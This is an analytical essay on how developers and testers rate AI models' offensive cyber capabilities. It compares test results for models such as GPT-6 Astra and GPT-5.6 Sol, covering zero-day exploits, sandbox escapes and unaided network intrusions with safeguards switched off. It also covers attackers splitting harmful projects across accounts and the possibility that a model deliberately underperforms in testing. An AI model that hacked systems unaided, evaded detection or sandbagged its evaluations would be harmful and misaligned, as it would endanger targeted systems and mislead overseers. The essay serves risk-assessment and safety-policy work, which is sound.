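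Neither model solved any of the seven "Elite" challenges. If Astra had a 39 per cent chance on each, as it did on the hard challenges, it would fail all seven only about 3 per cent of the time (0.61⁷), so the Elite challenges are probably harder. But seven challenges are too few to show that the models can't solve any at this level, because a model with a 20 per cent chance on each would fail all seven about 21 per cent of the time.

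Astra's successes included a zero-day in a widely used open-source database. An attacker who could reach a vulnerable server over the network could run commands on it. Astra also took control of a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had turned off the browser's content sandbox, so a real attacker would also need a flaw that let them escape the sandbox. On an up-to-date mobile device, the model found a way for an app that was only allowed to read text messages to change or delete them.

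Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, whereas in OpenAI's tests Astra broke out of a browser's sandbox and took over a hardened operating system. The difference may come from the set-ups. OpenAI gave the model web access, up to 64 subagents and more than a day on one target. Irregular's test environments had no public internet access, and it reports neither its harness nor its token limit. The two companies may also mean different things by "hardened". Without knowing Irregular's harness and token limit, a rater cannot tell whether the attacks failed because of the model's limits or the test's.

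Astra was barely better than Sol at avoiding detection, although it improved on everything else. A state that wants to spy for years needs to stay hidden, and the Russian-linked group that Anthropic described had built agents specifically to get malware past security products. Avoiding detection may depend on expert engineering for longer than finding flaws does.

Irregular concludes that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. Irregular is not completely independent, since it worked with OpenAI on the evaluation and publicly thanked the company for its commitment to testing. But it published Astra's failures as well as its successes, and the failures are the main evidence against the Critical rating.

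### What "without human intervention" excludes

An exploit counts towards the first Critical condition only if the model finds the flaw and writes the exploit "without human intervention". The phrase clearly rules out human guidance while the model works. OpenAI notes that researchers who use AI to search for flaws usually guide it. They direct the agent, have it expand on their own ideas, point it at a part of the program they know well, and stop it from pursuing dead ends. The experts in the Astra tests could not guide the model in any of these ways.

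It is less clear whether the phrase excludes work people did before the run. The table compares the wording with what OpenAI did in its expert-led tests.

| Help from people | Does the wording exclude it? | Astra's expert-led tests |
|---|---|---|
| A goal, source code, debuggers and a general-purpose harness | No | Provided |
| A hacking harness that experts spent months building for use on many targets | No | Not used |
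| Advance notes on where to look in this particular target | Unclear | Not allowed |
| Advice during the run on which ideas to pursue or drop | Yes | Not allowed |
| A request to adapt a finished attack to another version of the target | Unclear | Made once, in the browser test |
| Checking afterwards that the exploit works | No | Allowed |

The most natural reading of OpenAI's framework permits engineering done beforehand. The framework calls for testing with the best available harnesses, which someone has to build first, and it refers to a "tool-augmented" model. Most people would also say that the AI Cyber Challenge final ran without human intervention, even though the teams had spent a long time preparing.

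Some limit is still needed to rule out a harness that already contains the finished attack. A sensible one is that the harness must work on targets its builders did not have in mind. This would allow a general handbook on exploiting memory errors but not a note that names the faulty function. The other Critical condition, on novel attack strategies, has a stricter limit. The model may start with only a high-level goal, which rules out a harness that supplies a detailed attack plan.

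OpenAI's tests were stricter than the wording of the first condition requires. The experts could not contribute any knowledge, so a handbook written for the tests would probably have broken the rules. This restriction made the result easier to attribute to the model, but it also excluded expert knowledge, which the condition allows and a well-resourced attacker would certainly use.

The request to adapt the browser attack is a minor exception. The experts noticed that they had chosen the wrong version, which was too weak a target, and asked Astra to attack the official release instead. Their request included no ideas about how to do so. Astra might still have needed more or less time if it had started with the official release.

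In both September documents, OpenAI also explained the rating more loosely, as an ability to act "without a person guiding each step". Read literally, that would include a model whose user guides every second step, but the condition itself would not. The formal wording should decide, but the difference matters in practice because a group with skilled hackers would normally guide the model where it gets stuck. A model that finds zero-days in many hardened systems only with such guidance could be extremely dangerous when used by that group and still not meet the first Critical condition.

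### Well-resourced attackers in OpenAI's safeguards

OpenAI considers state attackers more directly after it has rated the model, when it designs safeguards. Its threat model for Astra covers well-resourced attackers and smaller operations. The scenarios include an exploit that can spread by itself through a widely used system, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the international financial system that causes billions of dollars of damage. For each one, OpenAI asks whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort the attack requires.

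This question is about uplift and allows for human help at every stage. OpenAI also considers people who split a harmful project into harmless-looking parts across several accounts, much as the attackers in the 2025 campaign did with Claude. In effect, OpenAI rated the model by what it can do in a standard harness, then chose safeguards with stronger attackers in mind. This works as long as the model is rated at least High, because a model rated lower would not need the same safeguards, no matter how much a state could do with it.

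### The UK AI Security Institute's network

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tests models for public authorities but does not set developers' ratings. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder networks in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises the government on cyber defence.

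The hardest of these, Zero Energy, imitates a business network whose design has been through a security review. Earlier practice networks usually contain a route that the designers planted for the attacker to find. AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that Zero Energy has no planted route, so a model has to discover a route that the designers missed. This avoids the common objection that a benchmark's designers have already done part of the thinking.

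The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into the network without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. If the attempts were independent, a model with a success rate below about 78 per cent would have less than a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in all 12.

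The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, a twentieth of the $1,000 that RAND allows for OC1, its weakest category of attacker. If runs like this are typical, an amateur's main obstacle would be access to models without cyber safeguards, rather than money or engineering. The institute had switched those safeguards off, which users of the public versions cannot do.

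Thesis9 also notes that no security team was watching the network and that an error in the setup gave the model a head start. Both make the test easier than a real attack. If the error helped all three models equally, the comparison between them is still fair, but the success rate is too high by an unknown amount. The lack of defenders matters particularly for Astra because its results on evasion in Irregular's tests were mediocre.

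These results make the Critical rating more plausible but do not settle the disagreement over hardened targets. A network that has passed a design review is better protected than most, but is a different kind of target from the latest version of a browser that thousands of researchers have examined. OpenAI, Irregular and the institute each decide what counts as well defended, and the Critical conditions depend heavily on that decision.

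### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the European Union

Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's counterpart to OpenAI's framework, made a similar promise to test models without their safety mechanisms and to consider what a realistic attacker could gain from harnesses, fine-tuning and expert prompting. But the policy listed cyber operations as an area for further study and set no formal threshold for them, so there was no cyber rating for these tests to affect.

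Anthropic's best-known cyber tests, of Mythos Preview in Claude Code, used little engineering. The results led Anthropic to limit the model to invited organisations. Others might have got more out of the model with a better system, but as with Astra, a simple set-up was enough because the model did so well in it.

Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework comes closer to a forecast, because it looks beyond the best existing harness to those likely to come. The company tries to give a model suitable harnesses and other aids so that its tests also cover the systems people are likely to build with it. The safety tests that Rodriguez and colleagues at Google published the same year used a more basic set-up than Google's security researchers had built for Project Naptime a year earlier, so another part of the company already knew how to get more out of a model.

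The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has the most direct rule on attackers. Independent experts drew it up in 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Signatories commit to eliciting a model's capabilities at least as well as the relevant misusers realistically could, for example through harnesses, tools and fine-tuning. They also commit to testing models with tools and harnesses like those that people are expected to use.

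The word "realistically" excludes the best conceivable system, and because the Code refers to relevant misusers, the required effort can vary with the threat. If a developer's risk scenario involves an amateur, a published harness may be enough. If it involves a state, the developer would have to extrapolate from smaller efforts or use an engineered system that someone else has built. The Code doesn't specify how many people, months or dollars the effort should involve.

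The tests still vary, partly because developers share no standard method of elicitation, as the Frontier Model Forum found in February 2026. The Forum advises developers to write down what an attack requires. That would make their assumptions visible, but each developer would still choose its own assumptions.

### What the texts promise and what the tests do

None of these texts calls for excluding engineered performance from a model's risk rating. OpenAI, Anthropic and the EU Code all tie testing to what attackers could achieve, and Google DeepMind ties it to the systems people will probably build.

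| Organisation | Written rule | Tests described above |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Use the best available harnesses and aim for the high end of what attackers could extract | Standard harness, a lot of computation, no expert ideas |
| Anthropic | Consider a realistic attacker's harnesses, fine-tuning and prompting; no formal cyber threshold in 2025 | Coding assistant with a simple method for choosing files |
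| Google DeepMind | Include harnesses that people are likely to build | Basic agent with 30 commands per challenge in 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice | Match the realistic abilities of relevant misusers | Carried out by the developers |
| AI Security Institute | Does not assign the ratings | Unaided attacks on a simulated network with safeguards off |

The developers mostly test as if expert engineering did not count, even though their rules imply that it does. They may do this for practical reasons, not because they think it shouldn't count. Engineered systems are expensive to build and hard to compare, and a model's success in a coding assistant is easier to interpret. More engineering could not have raised Astra's rating, which was already at the highest level.

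GPT-5.6 Sol, which is rated High, is harder to judge. It solved 34 FrontierCyber challenges, but it never broke into Zero Energy, and its CyberGym score was well below the best engineered system's. Under OpenAI's rule, Sol's rating should reflect what it could do in the best available harness. The Astra system card includes Sol in nearly every comparison but gives no result for it in an engineered system, so readers cannot tell how far below Critical it would be with the help a state could provide.

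## Rules for counting engineered performance

Developers usually know how a model performs in a standard harness, but know much less about how it would perform in an engineered system. They need a rule for turning this knowledge into a rating. They could use the standard result unadjusted, pay for further engineering, add an allowance for the gains that engineering might bring, rate engineered systems separately, or wait until someone builds a better system and then rate the model again.

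### One model under five rules

Suppose a model succeeds on 30 per cent of a set of hacking tasks in a standard harness. It succeeds on 55 per cent after experts spend four person-weeks working on a harness for it, and on 80 per cent after 26 person-weeks. The developer gives a model the higher of two ratings if it succeeds on at least 50 per cent of the tasks.

| Rule | Figure the rater uses | Over the threshold? |
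|---|---|---|
| Rate on a standard harness only | 30% | No |
| Grant evaluators the effort a named attacker could afford | 30% for an attacker who does no engineering, 55% for one with four expert weeks, 80% for one with 26 | Only for an attacker with about four weeks or more |
| Add a 15-point safety margin to the standard result | 45% | No |
| Publish separate ratings for the model and for notable systems | 30% for the model, 55% and 80% for the two systems | The model no, both systems yes |
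| Re-rate when a stronger system appears | 30% at release, 55% or 80% later | Not at release, but yes once the rater learns of either system |

The rules disagree because the threshold lies between the model's score without engineering and its scores with it. Every rule would put the model over a threshold of 20 per cent, and none would put it over one of 90 per cent. The choice of rule therefore matters most for a model that falls somewhat short of the threshold in a standard harness.

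### Rating on a standard harness only

This rule is cheap, and other testers can check the result. It also lets a developer compare models without wondering whose engineers were better.

The rule's main defect is that its errors always understate the risk. An attacker whose own harness works worse than the standard one can switch back, so engineering can only raise what the attacker achieves. In the example, the model would keep the lower rating even though one expert could take it past the threshold in a month.

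The rule also has to name the harness, since a model's score can vary widely from one coding assistant to another. The rater must also switch off the model's safeguards, because a low score caused by refusals is not evidence of low ability. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested many models in the same harness on Cybench, a set of 39 challenges from hacking contests. Claude Fable 5 refused in all 117 runs and scored zero. GPT-5.6 Sol refused in 106 and scored 9.4 per cent, while GPT-5.5, a weaker model, scored 94.1 per cent.

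### Granting a named attacker's effort

Under this rule, the rater specifies an attacker's staff, time and money, then either gives the evaluators the same resources or extrapolates from tests with fewer. The best argument for the rule is that it ties the rating to the threat model and lets others challenge the assumption about the attacker. At least one developer, Magic, has written a threshold in this form. It treats a model as Critical if, among other possibilities, a malicious person with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate would have a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure when given three months and $1 million of computing (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*).

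The main defect is that the rating can depend on which attacker the rater assumes. If the invented model's score rises evenly over the first four weeks, it crosses the threshold after 3.2 weeks, so a rater who assumes three weeks of work would disagree with one who assumes four, and neither figure is obviously wrong. The choice is easier for strong attackers. RAND's OC3 category assumes ten professionals working for several months. Three months of their work is about 130 expert weeks, five times what the 80 per cent system needed.

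#### What $36 of computing adds

Some improvements need no expert. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave an imagined attacker a fixed computing budget but no stronger model, expert advice or worked solutions. They excluded this outside help partly because it would have made the model's own contribution harder to identify. The attacker started with an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, in an existing harness for hacking contests, and could change the agent in five ways.

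| Change | What the attacker does | When the attacker uses the computing |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | Starts the task again until an attempt succeeds | During the attack |
| Longer attempts | Allows more rounds of commands and replies | During the attack |
| Prompt refinement | Has the model study its last failure and add to its own instructions | During the attack |
| Self-training | Trains the model further on its own successes at practice tasks | Beforehand |
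| Workflow refinement | Has the model redesign the harness, guided by scores on practice tasks | Beforehand |

The tasks for the main comparison came from a contest for high-school students. Wei and colleagues removed 10 unsolvable ones, used 54 for practice and kept 36 for the test. The unmodified agent solved 58 per cent of the test tasks in a single attempt. With eight hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, the attacker could raise this by more than 40 per cent, to at least 81 per cent. The computing cost less than $36. Prompt refinement helped most. Self-training using only 33 successful attempts also improved the agent.

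Much of this gain probably comes from repeated attempts, because the baseline allowed one attempt and the best results allowed several. If every task had the same 58 per cent chance of success and the attempts were independent, a second attempt alone would raise the score to 82 per cent. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so a second attempt would add less.

An attacker can only retry where the target allows it. Someone looking for a flaw in a downloaded program can restart it as often as they like, but a login page may lock the account after a few wrong passwords. Wei and colleagues found the largest gains on targets that an attacker can reset. Self-training and workflow refinement would help against a target that allows one attempt, but they need more computing before they improve performance. A rater who applies this rule should therefore set a different number of attempts for each kind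 of target. Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators raise the number and length of attempts until the score stops rising, and publish evidence that it has levelled off.

How soon the score stops rising depends on the model and the task, so an effort curve for one model or task cannot replace a curve for another. Kassianik and colleagues capped spending on the model for each Cybench attempt. The open-weight DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1 per cent of the challenges at a limit of $0.80 and 86.4 per cent at $2.10, while GPT-5.5 solved most of what it could within the lower limit. In a defensive exercise that involved investigating past break-ins, doubling DeepSeek's limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0 to 73.9 per cent.

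#### What a much larger budget added

OpenAI assumed a far richer attacker when it tested gpt-oss, its open-weight model, before release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who could not train such a model from scratch but had machine-learning expertise and at least $1 million to spend on computing. The researchers played this attacker themselves, using OpenAI's own training methods.

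OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two gpt-oss models, on 264 hacking contest challenges with a terminal, security tools and web browsing. It blocked websites that held the solutions and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. The training raised the model's score on that test by less than the margin of error, and the model still scored below OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had rated below High. On five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints.

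Wallace and colleagues then tried training gpt-oss on another model's successful attempts, and having it propose several actions at each step and pick the best. Neither method added more than four percentage points. They estimated from a fitted curve that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75 per cent of them. A well-resourced attacker might manage that many while searching open-source code in a private lab, but that many attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

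Wei and colleagues achieved a large gain for $36, while OpenAI achieved almost none with an assumed budget of over $1 million. This is partly because OpenAI already counted a challenge as solved if one of 12 attempts succeeded, so its baseline included much of what Wei and colleagues counted as improvement. OpenAI's challenges were also harder, and gpt-oss had already been through extensive training of a similar kind. The model never refused the cyber tasks, so removing refusals did not improve its results. Most of its failures came from poor general skills, such as wasting time on slow commands or stopping too early.

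The test also covered training much more thoroughly than harnesses. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data contained no real zero-days and that they used a simple harness, when one with subagents might have done better. They cite the network attacks by Singer and colleagues, in which the Incalmo harness made an enormous difference. The result is therefore good evidence that more training of this kind would not have made gpt-oss a strong hacker in 2025, but weak evidence about what months of harness engineering would have done. To define an attacker's effort, the rater has to state both the budget in dollars and how the attacker spends it.

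#### When evaluators may stop

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) offers a standard for how hard evaluators should try to bring out a model's abilities. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The template breaks down the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk into narrower claims about particular attackers, the tasks that represent their attacks, and the model's results on those tasks. One of these claims is that the evaluators did not under-elicit, meaning that they brought out as much ability as the threat requires.

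This claim can be wrong if the evaluators did too little work or the model deliberately did badly. The amount of work needed depends on the attacker. Limited effort may be enough for an unsophisticated attacker, but for the most capable attackers, evaluators should improve the prompts, tools, harness and training over several rounds, until the model no longer fails for trivial reasons and further work brings diminishing returns. Ideally, they would stop only when they know of no method that would predictably produce a large improvement. Outsiders should then review a report of this work and the records of individual runs.

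Diminishing returns alone are a poor reason to stop improving a system. The hypothetical model gains about 6 points a week for the first four weeks and about 1 point a week after that. An evaluator who stopped once a week's work added less than 2 points might finish at around 55 per cent, although a patient attacker would eventually reach 80. For a rating that covers state attackers, evaluators should keep working when progress is slow or extrapolate from it.

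Goemans and colleagues give two reasons why even thorough evaluators may fall short. Attackers may keep their improvements secret, and a state may have a private collection of flaws to train on. In both cases, they propose setting the threshold conservatively, which amounts to adding a safety margin.

### Adding a safety margin

A margin takes almost no work to add and allows for systems that no evaluator has built or heard of. Its main defect is that somebody has to guess its size. A 15-point margin brings the invented model to only 45 per cent, and changing the rating would take at least 20 points. Matching the four-week system would take 25 points, and matching the 26-week system would take 50.

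Adding 15 points to every score has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 50 to 35 per cent. A model that scores 36 per cent in the standard harness and gains nothing from engineering would get the higher rating, while the invented model, which gains a great deal, would not.

Measured gains from engineering vary too much to support one figure. On CyberGym, depthfirst's system outscored Claude Opus 4.5 by only 3 points, while Incalmo raised Claude Sonnet 4's success on simulated networks by 85 points. Averaging these results would not produce a sensible margin because they involve different tasks and models.

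A rater could get a better estimate by building engineered systems around several earlier models and measuring the gains on the tasks used for the rating. If the gains were 8, 14, 22 and 35 points, a 15-point margin would have been too small for two of the four models. A larger margin would be safer, though a new model might benefit from an engineered system in ways the earlier ones did not.

#### Earlier attempts to allow for improvement

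*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques for improving a model after its initial training, such as tool use, prompting and harnesses. It estimated how much more computing a developer would have needed in training to get the same benefit. For most techniques the estimate was more than five times as much, and for some more than 20 times. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original training, so many people could afford to improve a model. But the review covered AI in general, and a fivefold increase in training does not translate into a fixed number of points on a hacking test. Experiments like those of Wei and colleagues have since replaced such conversions with direct measurements on security tasks.

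An early version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a sixfold buffer, to leave room for a model to improve before it became dangerous. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it did not design its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, because it could not confidently predict one with its techniques. Some tests had also left out basic methods such as repeated attempts. Anthropic judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low. However, one of its staff members, commenting on the LessWrong post *anthropic rewrote its rsp*, said that there had been significant under-elicitation, but that the models were far enough below the thresholds for this not to matter. That defence of a margin is reasonable when a model is weak, but becomes less convincing as models approach the threshold.

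By May 2025, Anthropic had a more specific allowance in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). The company would test a model again after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. It also left a safety margin in case someone stole or modified the model in the months after testing, but conceded that the effect was very difficult to estimate. The allowance covered methods available to a moderately resourced group, but not everything a state could build. The policy didn't include a cyber rating, so the allowance never affected one.

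Anthropic replaced this approach when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and relies on reasoned arguments for safety instead of fixed safety levels. The company assesses its models' capabilities, the threats and its safeguards together in periodic Risk Reports. This is more flexible than a buffer, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether the company has allowed enough for later engineering.

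#### Probabilities in place of a fixed margin

Jackson and colleagues object to classifying a model as risky just above a threshold and safe just below it. They also note that tests often underestimate what determined attackers can do, and that developers seldom say whether they set a threshold with a novice or an expert user in mind. They propose using a Bayesian network to estimate the probability that a model has crossed a threshold, and updating the estimate as evidence arrives, such as test results, reports of attacks and expert judgement. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables in which new information about one changes the probabilities of others.

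In a very simple version for the invented model, suppose the rater thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that no relevant attacker will do any engineering within a year, a 35 per cent chance that the most determined one will put in four expert weeks, and a 25 per cent chance that it will put in 26. Either amount of work would take the model past the threshold, so the probability that an attacker does this is 60 per cent. Now suppose a security company reports attackers experimenting with a new harness. If such a report is twice as likely when attackers will do serious engineering as when they won't, the odds rise from 1.5 to 3, and the probability from 60 to 75 per cent. If the developer had decided to give the higher rating at 70 per cent, the report would raise the rating without any new test.

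This method still relies on guesses, but it makes them visible. If the rater had started with a 60 per cent chance of no engineering, the same report would have raised the probability only from 40 to about 57 per cent. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce, that experts disagree, and that someone must keep revising the network, including its structure. Statistics also cannot determine what probability is intolerable.

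### Publishing separate ratings

Separate ratings give the most complete information. A defender could see that the hypothetical model reaches 30 per cent in a standard harness and 80 per cent in a particular system. Each builder could then protect its own product, for example by checking who its customers are.

The main defect is that the model's safeguards still depend on its own rating. If the developer releases the model with light safeguards because it scored 30 per cent, an attacker can spend four weeks building an unrated system that scores 55 per cent. Restricting the rated systems would not prevent this, and it may not even keep those systems away from attackers, since modified copies of ARTEX remained in use after its author withdrew it.

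The number of ratings would also grow quickly. Ten models and ten harnesses make 100 combinations, and a rater would have to decide which are notable. The ratings would never cover systems that states build in secret.

A developer could solve the first problem by rating a model at least as high as the best system that the relevant attackers could obtain or build with it. The invented model would then get the higher rating if those attackers could put in four weeks of expert work. This is the same as the rule that assumes the effort a named attacker could make, except that the developer also publishes some extra information.

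### Re-rating when a stronger system appears

Re-rating relies on evidence instead of a forecast, and it avoids restricting defenders in ways that may never become necessary. It is also suitable because harnesses improve while a model is in use.

The main defect is the delay. Suppose one expert starts building a system for the hypothetical model on the day of release, publishes nothing for 26 weeks, and then announces a score of 80 per cent. The model passed the threshold by about the fourth week, so its rating was too low for at least 22 weeks. If the builder is a spy agency, it probably won't publish at all.

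Raters can shorten the delay by not waiting for an announcement. Goemans and colleagues suggest that evaluators continuously monitor public agent rankings and other places where people share improvements, and that developers decide in advance how they will revise a safety case. Retesting on a fixed schedule catches unannounced improvements, but testing too often can reduce the quality of the work. Anthropic lengthened its interval from three months to six in 2024 to avoid rushed elicitation.

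A new system should lead to a new test of the model, but the rating need not change. After OpenAI released gpt-oss, both versions of the model found the FreeBSD flaw when run inside Aisle's scanner. OpenAI's pre-release test had not covered real zero-days, so this result was a good reason to test the model again. But rediscovering one flaw is not enough to reach OpenAI's High level.

### Hosted and open-weight models

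The harm from a late re-rating depends on whether the developer still controls the model. A hosted model runs only on the developer's or its partners' computers, so every request passes through systems that the developer can change. For example, Anthropic's generally available models block most cyber work, and qualifying security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access with fewer blocks (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). If a new harness made one of these models more dangerous, Anthropic could tighten the filters, reserve more functions for vetted users or withdraw the model, all without retraining it.

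This kind of control is useful only if the developer notices the danger and is willing to act. Goemans and colleagues warn that an attack may do its damage before anyone can respond, and that developers have strong commercial reasons not to shut down a model. Hosting also no longer helps if someone steals the parameters, because the thief then has the model permanently.

Once an open-weight model is released, its developer can raise the rating and remove the download, but existing copies keep working. The new rating can still serve as a warning to defenders and influence the developer's next release.

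A new harness can lead to much more harm with an open-weight model than with a hosted one. Suppose a harness appears six months after a model's release and lets attackers carry out ten more successful attacks a week than they could with any alternative. If the model is hosted and the host blocks this use after two weeks, the attackers gain 20 successful attacks. If the model is open-weight and attackers use it until two years after its release, they gain about 780, or fewer if a better open-weight model comes out in the meantime.

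For a hosted model, a developer can reasonably start with a modest allowance for engineering and correct it later. An open-weight model needs a forecast before release that covers the whole period in which attackers might use it. In the example, that means comparing the threshold with 80 per cent or more, unless the developer has good reason to think no relevant attacker will put in 26 expert weeks. Wallace and colleagues add that developers should consider absolute risk as well as the increase over existing open-weight models.

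A developer that is unsure could host the model first and publish the parameters some months later. In the meantime, it could see which systems people build around the model, then test the model in the best of them. This would not reveal what secret groups have built, but the developer would learn part of the effort curve while it could still decide not to publish.
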